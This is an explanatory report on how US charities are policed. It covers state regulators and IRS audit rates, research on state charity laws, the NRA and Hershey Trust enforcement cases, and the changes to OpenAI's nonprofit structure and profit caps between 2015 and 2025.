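Hansmann considered three groups that might police nonprofits: state officials, the IRS and patrons. Most attorneys general assigned little or no staff to the work, and no state had an effective system of financial reporting. States that did make an organised effort often looked only at charitable trusts. Hansmann suspected that enforcement was weak partly because the law set such low and unclear standards for nonprofit corporations that officials had little reason to pursue anything short of grotesque fraud.

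The IRS had its own reasons to limit enforcement. It usually had to prove that a payment to an insider was excessive, and its main penalty, revoking the charity's tax exemption, often hurt the people the charity served. The IRS also exists mainly to raise revenue, and a successful case against an insider raised little. Between 1969 and 1974, it audited nearly every private foundation but only 9,000 of the 80,000 public charities that filed returns.

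Hansmann wanted courts to let patrons sue. To address the fear of harassing lawsuits, he looked at two states that had already allowed such suits. From 1945, Wisconsin let any ten donors or beneficiaries sue over a charitable trust if the attorney general refused to. He found no reported case of them doing so before the state replaced the law in 1969. New Jersey's courts had let beneficiaries sue by the late 1960s, and he found no reported suits by them in the following decade.

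This is good evidence against a flood of lawsuits, but it also casts doubt on how much enforcement patrons would add. A donor who spends $200,000 on lawyers to recover $2 million for a charity gets none of the $2 million. Hansmann recognised that the real difficulty was giving people enough reason to sue. Yet to prevent frivolous cases, he proposed that all the money recovered go to the organisation, which leaves people very little reason to sue. Paying successful plaintiffs' legal costs out of the recovery would help. Even without that, the possibility of a suit might make some directors more careful.

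### How many people watch the charities

*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study of state oversight. The researchers reviewed the laws of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. In 2013 and 2014 they also surveyed the 61 offices that oversee charities, 92% of which replied, and interviewed officials at 39 of them.

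The 48 jurisdictions that reported had about 355 regulators, including accountants, investigators and support staff. About half of them had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff.

| Full-time-equivalent staff | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 15 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 |
| 10 or more | 9 |

The count of 355 regulators still seems to be the latest national one. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* lists 1,596,231 organisations under section 501(c)(3), or about 4,500 for each regulator. A regulator who works 1,800 hours a year could give each organisation 24 minutes a year. The true figure could be quite different, since the staff count is more than a decade old and leaves out eight jurisdictions. But even if the states had doubled their staff, each regulator would have more than 2,200 charities to watch.

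Regulators need to hear about transactions that put a lot of money at risk, but they don't need to study every small nonprofit, so the average matters less. Of 44 attorney general offices in the survey, 43% required notice of a merger and 41% required notice of a voluntary dissolution, but only 14% required notice when a nonprofit amended its articles. Where state law allows it, an amendment can turn a nonprofit into a company with shareholders. Health care conversion laws partly close this gap in notice requirements for hospitals and insurers.

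Officials also have other demands on their time. Asked about common areas of enforcement, 62% of the offices the researchers interviewed named fundraising abuses, and 36% named governance. Catching fake cancer charities is worthwhile, but it does little to stop a real hospital's board from overpaying its chairman for office space.

The survey recorded which kinds of action offices took but not how often, so an office that dissolved one charity in five years counts the same as one that dissolved fifty. Of the offices, 98% wrote to charities about violations, 88% obtained settlement agreements and 85% resolved matters informally. Most also used tougher measures, with 79% seeking injunctions and 53% obtaining court orders to dissolve charities.

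Lott and colleagues found that large and small offices were about equally likely to use most of these measures, although larger ones were more likely to bring criminal cases and seek restitution. In *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*, Adelstein and Boris analyzed the survey further and found preliminary signs that better-staffed states could enforce more. However, a one-time survey cannot show whether hiring another lawyer leads to more cases.

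### How often the IRS looks

The IRS examines very few of the annual returns that nonprofits file. MinistryWatch, which monitors Christian charities, reports that the IRS examined 666 in the fiscal year ending September 2024. *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), a blog post from the law firm Fox Rothschild, gives the yearly percentage changes from the IRS's Data Books. Combined with the 2024 count, these changes imply about 2,725 examinations in 2016 and 889 in 2025.

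The staff and revocation figures below come from *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS.

| Fiscal year | IRS staff overseeing exempt organisations | Annual returns examined | Exemptions revoked after an examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 550 | 1,383 | 94 |
| 2022 | 541 | 1,343 | 53 |
| 2023 | 496 | 1,029 | 141 |
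| 2024 | 646 | 666 | 87 |
| 2025 | 868 | 889 | 44 |

Exempt organisations filed about 1.5 million returns in 2025, and the IRS examined roughly one for every 1,700 filed, or 0.06%. In the early 1970s it audited about 2% of public charities a year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 total seems to include brief electronic notices from very small organisations. The chance of an examination is probably higher for a large charity.

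Counting employment and excise tax returns as well, the IRS completed 15% fewer examinations of exempt organisations in 2025 than in 2021. It also carried out 65% fewer compliance checks, which are lighter reviews of particular items on a return, and planned to leave the remaining checks to four employees. In 2025 the IRS automatically revoked 56,932 exemptions because organisations had filed nothing for three years, but only 44 after looking into an organisation's conduct.

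Fox Rothschild attributes the 33% rise in examinations in 2025 to the Trump administration's focus on tax-exempt organisations, particularly left-leaning ones and those formed by its adversaries. IRS managers told the inspector general that the increase was due to new staff. The IRS hired hundreds of agents in 2024, and training them took time away from examinations. The managers' account therefore fits the dip and recovery well, but it doesn't rule out political selection. If the IRS did choose targets for political reasons, more examinations would not mean more protection against insiders who take money.

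The increase may not last. From January 2025 to January 2026, 723 employees left the IRS division that oversees exempt organisations, pension plans and government bodies, a cut of about 32%. Many were still counted as employees during the 2025 fiscal year, so the table does not show the loss. If nobody replaced them, the division would have about 1,450 people, compared with 1,558 in 2021. A government shutdown in October 2025 also sent about 1,300 of its staff home. Figures for 2026 should be the first to show the effect on examinations clearly.

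In the earlier illustration, an insider with an even chance of converting the nonprofit kept the promise only if enforcement had more than an 11% chance of taking away the gain. The examination rate of 0.06% is far below that threshold, but examiners do not choose returns at random. Suppose insiders are taking money at one organisation in 100, and the IRS always examines those organisations first. It would examine about 6% of them each year. If insiders are taking money at only one in 1,000, it would examine 59%. Real examiners choose much less accurately, so the true chance must be lower in both cases.

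After examining a nonprofit, the IRS must still prove a violation and collect any money owed. But a conversion is much harder to hide than inflated rent. A state that requires notice of conversions has a good chance of learning about one in advance, even with a small staff.

### What the public can see

Most tax-exempt organisations must file a yearly return that anyone can read. Those that file the main version, Form 990, report their revenue, spending and assets, their directors and key employees, and what they paid their best-paid people. They also answer questions about governance and about dealings with insiders and their businesses. Journalists, watchdog groups and state officials rely on the form, and Sugin thought journalists and watchdog groups had become the most important enforcers of good conduct at charities.

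The form is better at showing that a deal exists than at showing whether it was fair. In the earlier example, a founder's company charged a school $6 million for work that cost the company $4 million. A properly completed form would disclose the payment but not the company's costs, so a reader could not tell that $2 million was profit.

The information in a nonprofit's annual return can be almost two years old by the time anyone sees it. If a nonprofit that uses the calendar year signs a contract in January 2025 and takes the usual extension, its return for that year is not due until November 2026. Organisations with receipts normally under $50,000 can file a short notice that says almost nothing about their money, and churches don't have to file at all.

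Nonprofits also fill in the form themselves. An independent audit provides some check on the figures, but Lott and colleagues found that only 22 states required charities to file audited accounts, usually once revenue passed a threshold such as $500,000. An auditor can confirm that the school paid $6 million without judging whether the service was worth that much.

### What a shortage of cases means

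Few charity cases reach a published decision, but this alone does not show that enforcement is weak. An attorney general is supposed to protect charities as well as police them, and a public lawsuit can frighten donors away from an organisation that does useful work. Sugin explains that a confidential agreement to replace a director or change a policy often serves the charity better. New York's 2012 settlement with Educational Housing Services, which became public, shows that settlements can be severe. The founder had siphoned off money, and directors who had gained nothing themselves agreed to pay $850,000 for failing to stop it.

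Private settlements leave everybody else uninformed. Other boards don't learn where the limits are, and Sugin blames secrecy and settlement for a "lack of law" that leaves lawyers with few decisions to guide them. Donors don't learn which charities had problems. A settlement also can't deter insiders elsewhere who never hear about it.

There might also be few cases because the threat of enforcement works, because most insiders are honest anyway, or because nobody is looking for violations. Different kinds of data would help tell these explanations apart.

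| If cases are few because... | Offices' files would show | Random audits would find | After staff cuts, violations would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices settle privately | Many settlements | Some violations, often already corrected | Probably rise |
| The threat deters | Few settlements | Few violations | Rise |
| Insiders are honest anyway | Few settlements | Few violations | Change little |
| Nobody looks | Few settlements | Many violations | Change little |

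The files are, in principle, the easiest of these to obtain. Each office could report how many complaints it received, how many it investigated and how each matter ended, without naming the charity. But only 49% of the offices in the 2016 survey tracked enforcement actions in their own state. NASCO's *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2024), from the association of state charity regulators, gathers enforcement cases state by state. It would be a useful start, though it probably misses matters that ended with an unpublicized letter.

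Random audits would show how common violations are, which ordinary examinations cannot do. According to the IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Accomplishments Letter*, 74.5% of the examinations of exempt organisations that it closed that year led to a change. But the IRS had chosen most of these returns because of a complaint, a claim or some other sign that they needed attention, so the figure is a poor guide to the average charity.

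The IRS's reviews of nonprofit hospitals show how a fall in cases can mislead. By law, the IRS must review each hospital's benefit to its community at least once every three years. Its reviewers referred 73 hospitals for examination in 2021 and none in 2023. The IRS also cut the review from 207 questions to 17 in 2023, which was probably the main cause of the drop. The IRS says that hospitals have come to understand the rules better, but a change in their behaviour is unlikely to explain such a sudden fall.

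Private settlements are a plausible explanation in the nine jurisdictions with ten or more staff, but much less so in the 15 with less than one full-time employee, because even an informal settlement requires somebody to read the complaint, examine the accounts and negotiate with the board. In those 15, either the threat of enforcement is enough to deter insiders or they face little enforcement at all. To find out which, researchers need to compare how nonprofits behave when oversight becomes stronger or weaker.

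## Does stronger enforcement change what nonprofits do?

State charity laws vary enough for researchers to compare how nonprofits behave under strict and lax laws. The main comparison, *Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2006), gave each state a point for each of 17 laws it had. Eleven of these help officials detect trouble, for example by requiring charities to register, have their accounts audited or tell the attorney general when they sell most of their assets. The other six help somebody act on what officials find, for example by letting directors sue or by limiting conversion to a for-profit company. Tennessee had all eleven detection laws and Hawaii had none.

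The scores are based on each state's laws, so a state gets the same score whether ten lawyers read the filings or nobody does. About half the states have fewer than three full-time regulators. The study therefore tests the effect of laws that let officials see and do more, whether or not officials use those powers.

### What went with stricter laws

Desai and Yetman matched the scores to the tax returns of 9,324 charities from 1987 to 2000 and 10,242 private foundations from 1994 to 2000. They left out churches, schools and hospitals, so the results don't cover the organisations that supply most of the evidence on conversions. Because tax returns rarely reveal outright theft, they used figures that attorneys general treat as warning signs, such as high pay for officers and low spending on the charity's purposes. Private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so Desai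 and Yetman also looked at how much the foundations paid out and how long they waited to do it.

The table compares a state at the 25th percentile, with six detection laws, to one at the 75th, with eight.

| Outcome | Typical level | Difference with two more detection laws |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a charity's spending that goes to its purposes | 79% | 0.6 percentage points higher |
| Officers' pay as a share of a charity's spending | 6% | About 0.2 points lower |
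| Charities spending at least as much on fundraising as they raise | 6% | Odds 20% to 31% lower |
| Foundation payouts as a share of the legal minimum | 113% | About 8 points higher |
| Foundations that delay payouts as long as they can | 27% | Odds about 6% lower |

(Desai and Yetman put the fall in the odds of wasteful fundraising at 37%, but the coefficients they report imply the smaller range above.)

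With two more laws, a charity that spends $10 million a year would spend about $60,000 more on its purposes and $20,000 less on officers' pay. These sums are modest, but the laws mostly require paperwork and cost little. The effect on pay is roughly similar in size to the 2% to 3% cut that followed when New York limited chief executives' influence over their own pay.

Desai and Yetman concluded that detection laws matter more than prosecution laws. They suggest that charities want to avoid any confrontation because donors leave at the first hint of wrongdoing. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that detection laws matter more is weaker than it appears. When they tested both kinds of law together, each law of either kind was associated with a 0.3 percentage point rise in charitable spending, but the estimate for prosecution laws was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Most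 states had four or five of the six prosecution laws, so there was little variation from which to estimate their effect.

How the laws are grouped also seems to matter. In a 2005 version of the paper, Desai and Yetman linked stronger nondistribution rules to charitable spending and stricter reporting rules to lower pay. It is safer to conclude that charities behaved somewhat better in stricter states than to credit any particular law.

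### Whether the laws caused the difference

The scores do not change over time, so the study cannot show how charities changed after a state tightened its laws. It compares Tennessee's charities with Hawaii's, and those states differ in many other ways. A state with watchful newspapers and demanding donors might have both stricter laws and more careful charities, even if the laws have no effect.

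Desai and Yetman tried to rule this out. Their results barely changed when they allowed for a state's age, urban population, poverty and unemployment. They also replaced each state's actual score with one predicted from characteristics such as its population and economic output, and found similar or larger effects. But this method works only if population affects charities solely through the law, and populous states probably also have more journalists and more charities competing for each donor.

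Another problem is that charities fill in their own returns. If officials are watching, a charity can improve its figures by recording more of a manager's time as programme work and less as administration, without providing any more help. Desai and Yetman themselves cite earlier research in which managers adjusted their accounts to look more charitable to regulators.

In one test, researchers looked at laws that required charities to notify the attorney general of major asset sales. Officers' pay tended to be higher when a charity sold property or equipment, which could mean that some of the proceeds went to them. This link was about a quarter weaker in states with a notice law, a result on the edge of statistical significance. As a check, the researchers repeated the test with cy pres, the doctrine for changing a charity's outdated purpose, which should have no bearing on asset sales. They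 found no significant effect, which somewhat reassured them. But only two states in their data lacked cy pres, so the check was unlikely to detect an effect even if one existed.

Desai and Yetman also looked at whether charities help most when people need it most. Among human services charities, a 10% rise in local incomes went with a 4.3% rise in charitable spending in states with few detection laws, and 3.2% in states with more. They read this as a sign that charities under stricter laws save in good years for use in bad ones. Even those charities tended to spend more when incomes rose, whereas an insurer would pay out more when incomes fell.

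Counting thefts would be more direct than reading ratios. The IRS now requires charities to disclose any significant "asset diversion", meaning theft or unauthorised use of assets, that they discover during the year. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) used these disclosures to study whether good governance prevents diversions, comparing eleven governance features across 1,528 charities from 2008 to 2012. But a charity can report only the diversions it notices. An audit might deter some thefts and expose others, so it can either lower or raise the number reported. Harris and colleagues also point out that many charities prefer to deal with fraud quietly because publicity can harm them. The study compares charities' own governance, so it bears on state oversight only where state law requires the features it examines, as it sometimes does with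 audits.

There is better evidence that conversion laws make hospitals less likely to convert, because researchers followed hospitals as states changed their laws. But a law can change what nonprofits do without making them serve their missions better, as two well-known cases show.

### New York against the National Rifle Association

In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group registered in New York as a charitable corporation. She accused Wayne LaPierre, who had run it for about three decades, and other executives of enriching themselves with its money. According to the ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*, the spending at issue included personal travel to the Bahamas and on an African safari.

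The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas, but a federal court rejected the petition in May 2021 because the NRA had not filed it in good faith (The Tactical Wire, 2024). James also failed to dissolve the NRA. She then asked for a court-appointed monitor, according to Brewer's *NRA Prevails Over NYAG's Bid for Dissolution, Compliance Monitor*, an account by the NRA's lawyers.

LaPierre resigned just before the trial began in January 2024. The next month, a jury found that the NRA had failed to administer its charitable funds properly. It found that LaPierre had caused $5.4 million in damage and Wilson Phillips, the former chief financial officer, $2 million. In July the judge, Joel Cohen, barred LaPierre from paid positions at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint a monitor (Michigan Public, 2024).

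The final judgment came in December 2024, four years and four months after James sued. It ordered LaPierre to pay the NRA $4.35 million and Phillips to pay it $2 million, with 9% interest (Insurance Journal, 2024). Cohen also ordered 13 changes to the NRA's governance and rejected seven others. The NRA must tell members each year what its leaders spend on first-class travel (The Trace, 2024), and nobody who sat on its audit committee between 2014 and 2022 may serve on it again. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the order against LaPierre and the ten-year ban. His lawyer said he would seek further review, so the NRA may wait longer for the money and could collect less than the courts ordered.

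An official with a political reason to investigate a charity can still find real wrongdoing. The NRA (2024) says James brought the case after promising during her election campaign to target it. The appeals court rejected LaPierre's retaliation claim. It held that James had probable cause, because public reports of misconduct came before her investigation and the investigation then produced ample evidence.

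The courts also matched the remedy to the harm. Insiders had misspent supporters' money, and under the final judgment the money goes back to the NRA to spend on its purposes. Dissolving the NRA would have been a poor way to protect those supporters, because it would have stopped the organization from pursuing its mission. James's suit did much better than New York's attempt to recover Richard Grasso's pay from the stock exchange, in which the state got nothing. Even so, the combined $6.35 million is a small return on six years of litigation, unless the case also changed how executives elsewhere behave.

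### Pennsylvania and the chocolate company

The Milton Hershey School Trust is a Pennsylvania charity that funds a boarding school for about 1,700 needy children. In 2002 it owned roughly a third of the Hershey Company's shares and controlled 77% of the votes. The shares made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets, so a few bad years for the company could have badly hurt the school. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes what happened when the trustees tried to sell.

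The state attorney general's office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify in December 2001. When the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the planned sale the following July, Hershey residents protested that a buyer would cut jobs. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor, and he and his opponent both opposed the sale. Fisher asked a local court to block it, arguing that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of any charitable trust. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its particular purpose, and that the trust's founding deed named only the school.

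On 4 September the judge temporarily halted the sale, citing the likely harm to employees and the community. Two weeks later, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and a joint $10.5 billion offer from Nestlé and Cadbury.

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the cancelled sale had been worth.

| Date in 2002 | News | Closing share price |
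|---|---|---|
| 24 July | None yet | $62.50 |
| 25 July | The trust plans to sell | $78.30 |
| 3 September | The court holds its hearing | $75.60 |
| 4 September | The judge halts the sale | $72.51 |
| 17 September | The trustees are still meeting | $73.81 |
| 18 September | The sale is off | $65.00 |

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market and subtracts that expected movement from the actual change on the day of the news. If the market rises 1% and a share that normally keeps pace with it rises 10%, the remaining 9% is the "abnormal return", which reflects what investors thought the news was worth. They found that Hershey's shares had an abnormal return of more than 25% when the plan became public and a loss of nearly 12% when the trustees abandoned it.

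They put the total loss to shareholders from blocking the sale at about $2.7 billion, of which the trust lost roughly $850 million, or 15% of its assets. The estimate depends on which price changes one counts. Based on the roughly 140 million shares implied by Wrigley's offer, the first day's rise was worth about $2.2 billion, but the last day's fall was worth only $1.2 billion. Investors had probably begun to doubt the sale well before the trustees gave up. Counting only the final fall puts the trust's loss at about $400 million. These last three figures are not adjusted for movements in the rest of the market, but the trust's loss was large on either estimate.

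Hershey's shares may have risen because investors expected better management or an eager buyer who would pay too much. The trust could have taken the money in either case, but the reason matters a great deal for Klick and Sitkoff's broader claim that blocking the sale made society poorer. If a buyer overpays, its shareholders lose what Hershey's shareholders gain, and if it closes a factory, part of what it saves comes out of the workers' wages.

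It is also unclear how much the children lost. The trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs, and the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, so the trust might not have spent another $850 million either. Selling would still have made the school's income safer, which is a benefit even if the shares later do well. But an attorney general mainly concerned with the trust's mission could have asked why such a rich charity served so few children.

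Fisher instead ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs. The $850 million works out to about $140,000 of the trust's money for each job he claimed. He lost the election. Ten trustees then stepped down, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. A new state law required trusts like Hershey's to notify the attorney general before selling control of a company. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary.

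### When politics and the mission agree

Desai and Yetman's index gives a state a point for requiring notice of asset sales, but it doesn't measure whether officials use the notice to stop insiders from buying cheaply or to keep a factory open. Counts of staff and cases have the same limitation. James and Fisher both enforced charity law, but James's case returned money to the charity, while Klick and Sitkoff estimate that Fisher's cost the charity involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

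Most attorneys general are elected, and voters dislike executives who spend charitable money on personal luxuries such as safaris. An ambitious official therefore has good reason to pursue insiders who misuse a charity's money, and it makes little difference to the charity whether the official wants justice or publicity. Voters' interests diverge from the charity's when it owns a large local employer, or when the people it serves are too young to vote or live in another state. This is often the case in sales and conversions. Studies of hospital sales found little sign that low prices were routine, though an official who blocks a sale may claim to be protecting the charity from a low price.

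Blocking sales can also protect bad managers, who might otherwise lose their jobs in a takeover. That threat was already weaker at nonprofit hospitals. Lewellen and colleagues found that other hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, compared with about 2.8% of similar nonprofit ones.

Defenders of the present system can reply that even unfair or poorly aimed oversight can deter insiders. An executive thinking of charging a family holiday to a charity only has to believe that the attorney general might look. An official who wants headlines may even deter insiders more than a conscientious one with no ambitions. If officials block good and bad conversions alike, insiders also have less reason to expect a profit from converting, so patrons can trust the nonprofit more, even though the charity loses some worthwhile deals.

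The reply is strongest for conspicuous abuses at famous organisations. Klick and Sitkoff observe that attorneys general seldom examine a charity closely until the press has made it a political issue. An inflated service contract at an obscure school is unlikely to attract that kind of coverage. Insiders may also feel fairly safe if the attorney general shares their charity's politics.

Deterrence also depends on the penalty. NBC News' *Former NRA CEO must pay $4.3 million for misappropriating the organization's funds* quotes the appeals court calling LaPierre's payment "compensatory in nature", meaning that it makes good the NRA's losses and is not a fine. Suppose an insider takes $5 million and has a one-in-five chance of having to give it back. The insider would still keep $4 million on average. To cancel out that gain, being caught would have to bring another $20 million in losses, counting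 legal fees, lost earnings and disgrace. Some executives would value their career and reputation that highly, but an insider close to retirement might not.

Political enforcement can also deter trustees from acting prudently. The Hershey trustees tried to make the school's money safer, as the attorney general's office had reportedly urged, and those who held out longest lost their positions. A careful trustee elsewhere might decide to leave a risky investment alone.

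## How did OpenAI's nonprofit commitment change between 2015 and 2025?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity with no shareholders. Ten years later, investors and employees owned about 74% of its business, and the charity owned the other 26%. The charity itself remained a charity, and the changes took place in businesses beneath it that could raise money from investors and pay them returns.

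OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Stage | Who had control | Who had the claim on profits | What the mission bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015: charity | The nonprofit's directors | No private person | All the charity's property |
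| March 2019: capped-profit partnership | The nonprofit's directors, who managed the partnership | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the nonprofit | Everything the partnership did, ahead of profit |
| November 2023: removal of Sam Altman | The same directors in law, but staff made them back down | No change | No change |
| December 2024: plan | Directors of a new public benefit corporation (PBC) | All shareholders, with no caps | The PBC's directors would balance it against profit |
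| May 2025: revised plan | The nonprofit, in a form still to be settled | All shareholders, with no caps | The same as in the December plan |
| October 2025: recapitalization | The nonprofit, by choosing the PBC's directors | The nonprofit 26%, Microsoft about 27%, others 47% | Safety and security decisions; elsewhere directors balance it against profit |

### A charity that could amend its purpose

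OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015 and later sent a copy to California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, the charity's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which it would seek to open-source "when applicable". The charity's property was "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. No income or assets could ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person, and if the charity dissolved, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or a government.

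In these clauses, OpenAI promised that insiders would not receive the profits and that the assets would serve a particular purpose. The clauses did not require the charity to do all its work itself or bar it from owning a company with investors.

The founding documents also gave the directors wide freedom. Under the bylaws, the serving directors were the charity's only members, so they elected and removed one another and voted on any amendment to the certificate. OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of law professors, former OpenAI employees and nonprofits, quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The coalition also cites the rule that a charity must use gifts for the purposes they were given for, so the amendment did not necessarily release earlier gifts from the old purpose.

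Early donors had other reasons to expect a research charity. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit entities or help develop commercial products. These were plans rather than commitments, so OpenAI could have described them honestly and changed them later. OpenAI raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk.

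California law required OpenAI to register with the state attorney general within 30 days of receiving its first assets. It received them in January 2016, but its registration form is stamped August 2017.

### Investors, with a limit on their returns

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" partnership called OpenAI LP. It said it needed to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission. OpenAI (2024) recalled estimating that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give.

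The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership and could run it directly. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, came before their financial interests. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

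Each investor's return had a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million would have to receive $1 billion before the cap had any effect. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could together receive a little over $10 billion.

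OpenAI negotiated later caps separately. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, but Fortune (2019) reported that it was not part of the first round, so the 100-fold cap did not apply to it. According to an online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple had fallen to single digits. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap would double in less than four years and be about six times as high after ten. An investment that started below the cap and grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

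The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the partnership. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general, says that the nonprofit received a capped stake of equal value in return, based on an independent valuation, and kept its right to the profits above everyone's caps.

This was a stronger promise about purpose than most companies make, but OpenAI reserved the right to revise it. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI called itself "legally and personally" committed to the mission but warned that it might update its structure as the world changed. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. He listed five safeguards: the nonprofit's control, the directors' duty to the mission, the board's independent majority, the profit caps and a rule reserving AGI technology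 for the nonprofit to govern. Nineteen months later, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

### The board uses its power

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board tried to replace the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that the board had removed him because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders with no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman.

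The 2019 rules were meant to produce a board like this one, most of whose members had no money at stake. But the staff's threat to leave brought Altman back within days. Most of the staff had worked for the partnership rather than the charity since 2019. Nonprofits and foundations that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 argued that employees had been protecting their share of the partnership's profits. OpenAI's lawyers called the accusation outrageous and said nothing supported it.

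Whatever the employees' motives, the directors could not have replaced 700 people. They had legal control of OpenAI, but it would have had few staff left if they had insisted on using that control. The episode doesn't show whether the board would have put the mission ahead of profit, because its announcement cited Altman's lack of candour and did not mention any decision in which mission and profit had conflicted.

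In the following months OpenAI added five independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stricter policy on conflicts of interest. Microsoft took a non-voting seat at board meetings, which it gave up in July 2024. OpenAI's lawyers say the nonprofit emerged "stronger than ever". Its board was larger and its procedures were better, but of the four directors who removed Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board in May 2025. The new directors had good reason to think that they couldn't dismiss Altman without the staff's consent either.

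### A plan to end the nonprofit's control, and its reversal

Altman told staff in September 2024 that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company, and OpenAI confirmed the plan in December. The partnership, by then a limited liability company, would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and would run the business. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares and spend its money on causes such as health care, education and science. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role.

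The plan resembled the sale of a nonprofit hospital to a chain. The nonprofit's stake would reportedly be worth about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation and 9% of the valuation investors were discussing by January 2025.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's earlier plan was public, and both attorneys general could threaten to oppose it.

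OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

In a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" could mean much less than before. The nonprofit had managed the LLC directly, under an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A controlling shareholder mainly chooses the directors, who run the company under their own legal duties, and in a public benefit corporation they must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If they released a profitable product that the nonprofit thought harmful, the nonprofit could perhaps replace them, but the new directors would have to strike the same balance.

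### What the nonprofit held after October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, which OpenAI (2025) valued at $135 billion, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. These figures imply the company was worth about $500 billion.

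The Foundation appoints all the PBC's directors and can remove them at any time. These rights come from its special Class N shares, which are separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell every ordinary share it owns and still control the board, as a critical commentary in Fortune (2026) points out. Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of the shares can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it.

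When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees safety. The Foundation can dismiss the PBC's directors, but the people making that decision would largely be those same directors.

Under the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation may now weigh profit alongside the mission in decisions such as pricing and lobbying, and in all others except those about safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. The rule reserving AGI for the nonprofit is also gone. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models used to end at AGI, but now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

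OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission in its tax filings, and Fortune (2026) traces the edits year by year. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the 2022 version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that the form filed in late 2025 dropped the references to safety and financial return. The new wording closely follows the purpose that has been in the certificate since 2020, though critics have put great weight on the change. The certificate and the PBC's own charter determine what directors must do, while the filing describes the mission to the public.

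### Which outcomes the cap mattered for

Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into OpenAI under a 100-fold cap. The investor receives the first $100 billion of profit, and the nonprofit receives everything after that. Under the alternative, the nonprofit owns 26% from the start and the investor owns the other 74%.

| Total profits ever paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
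|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | $2.6 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

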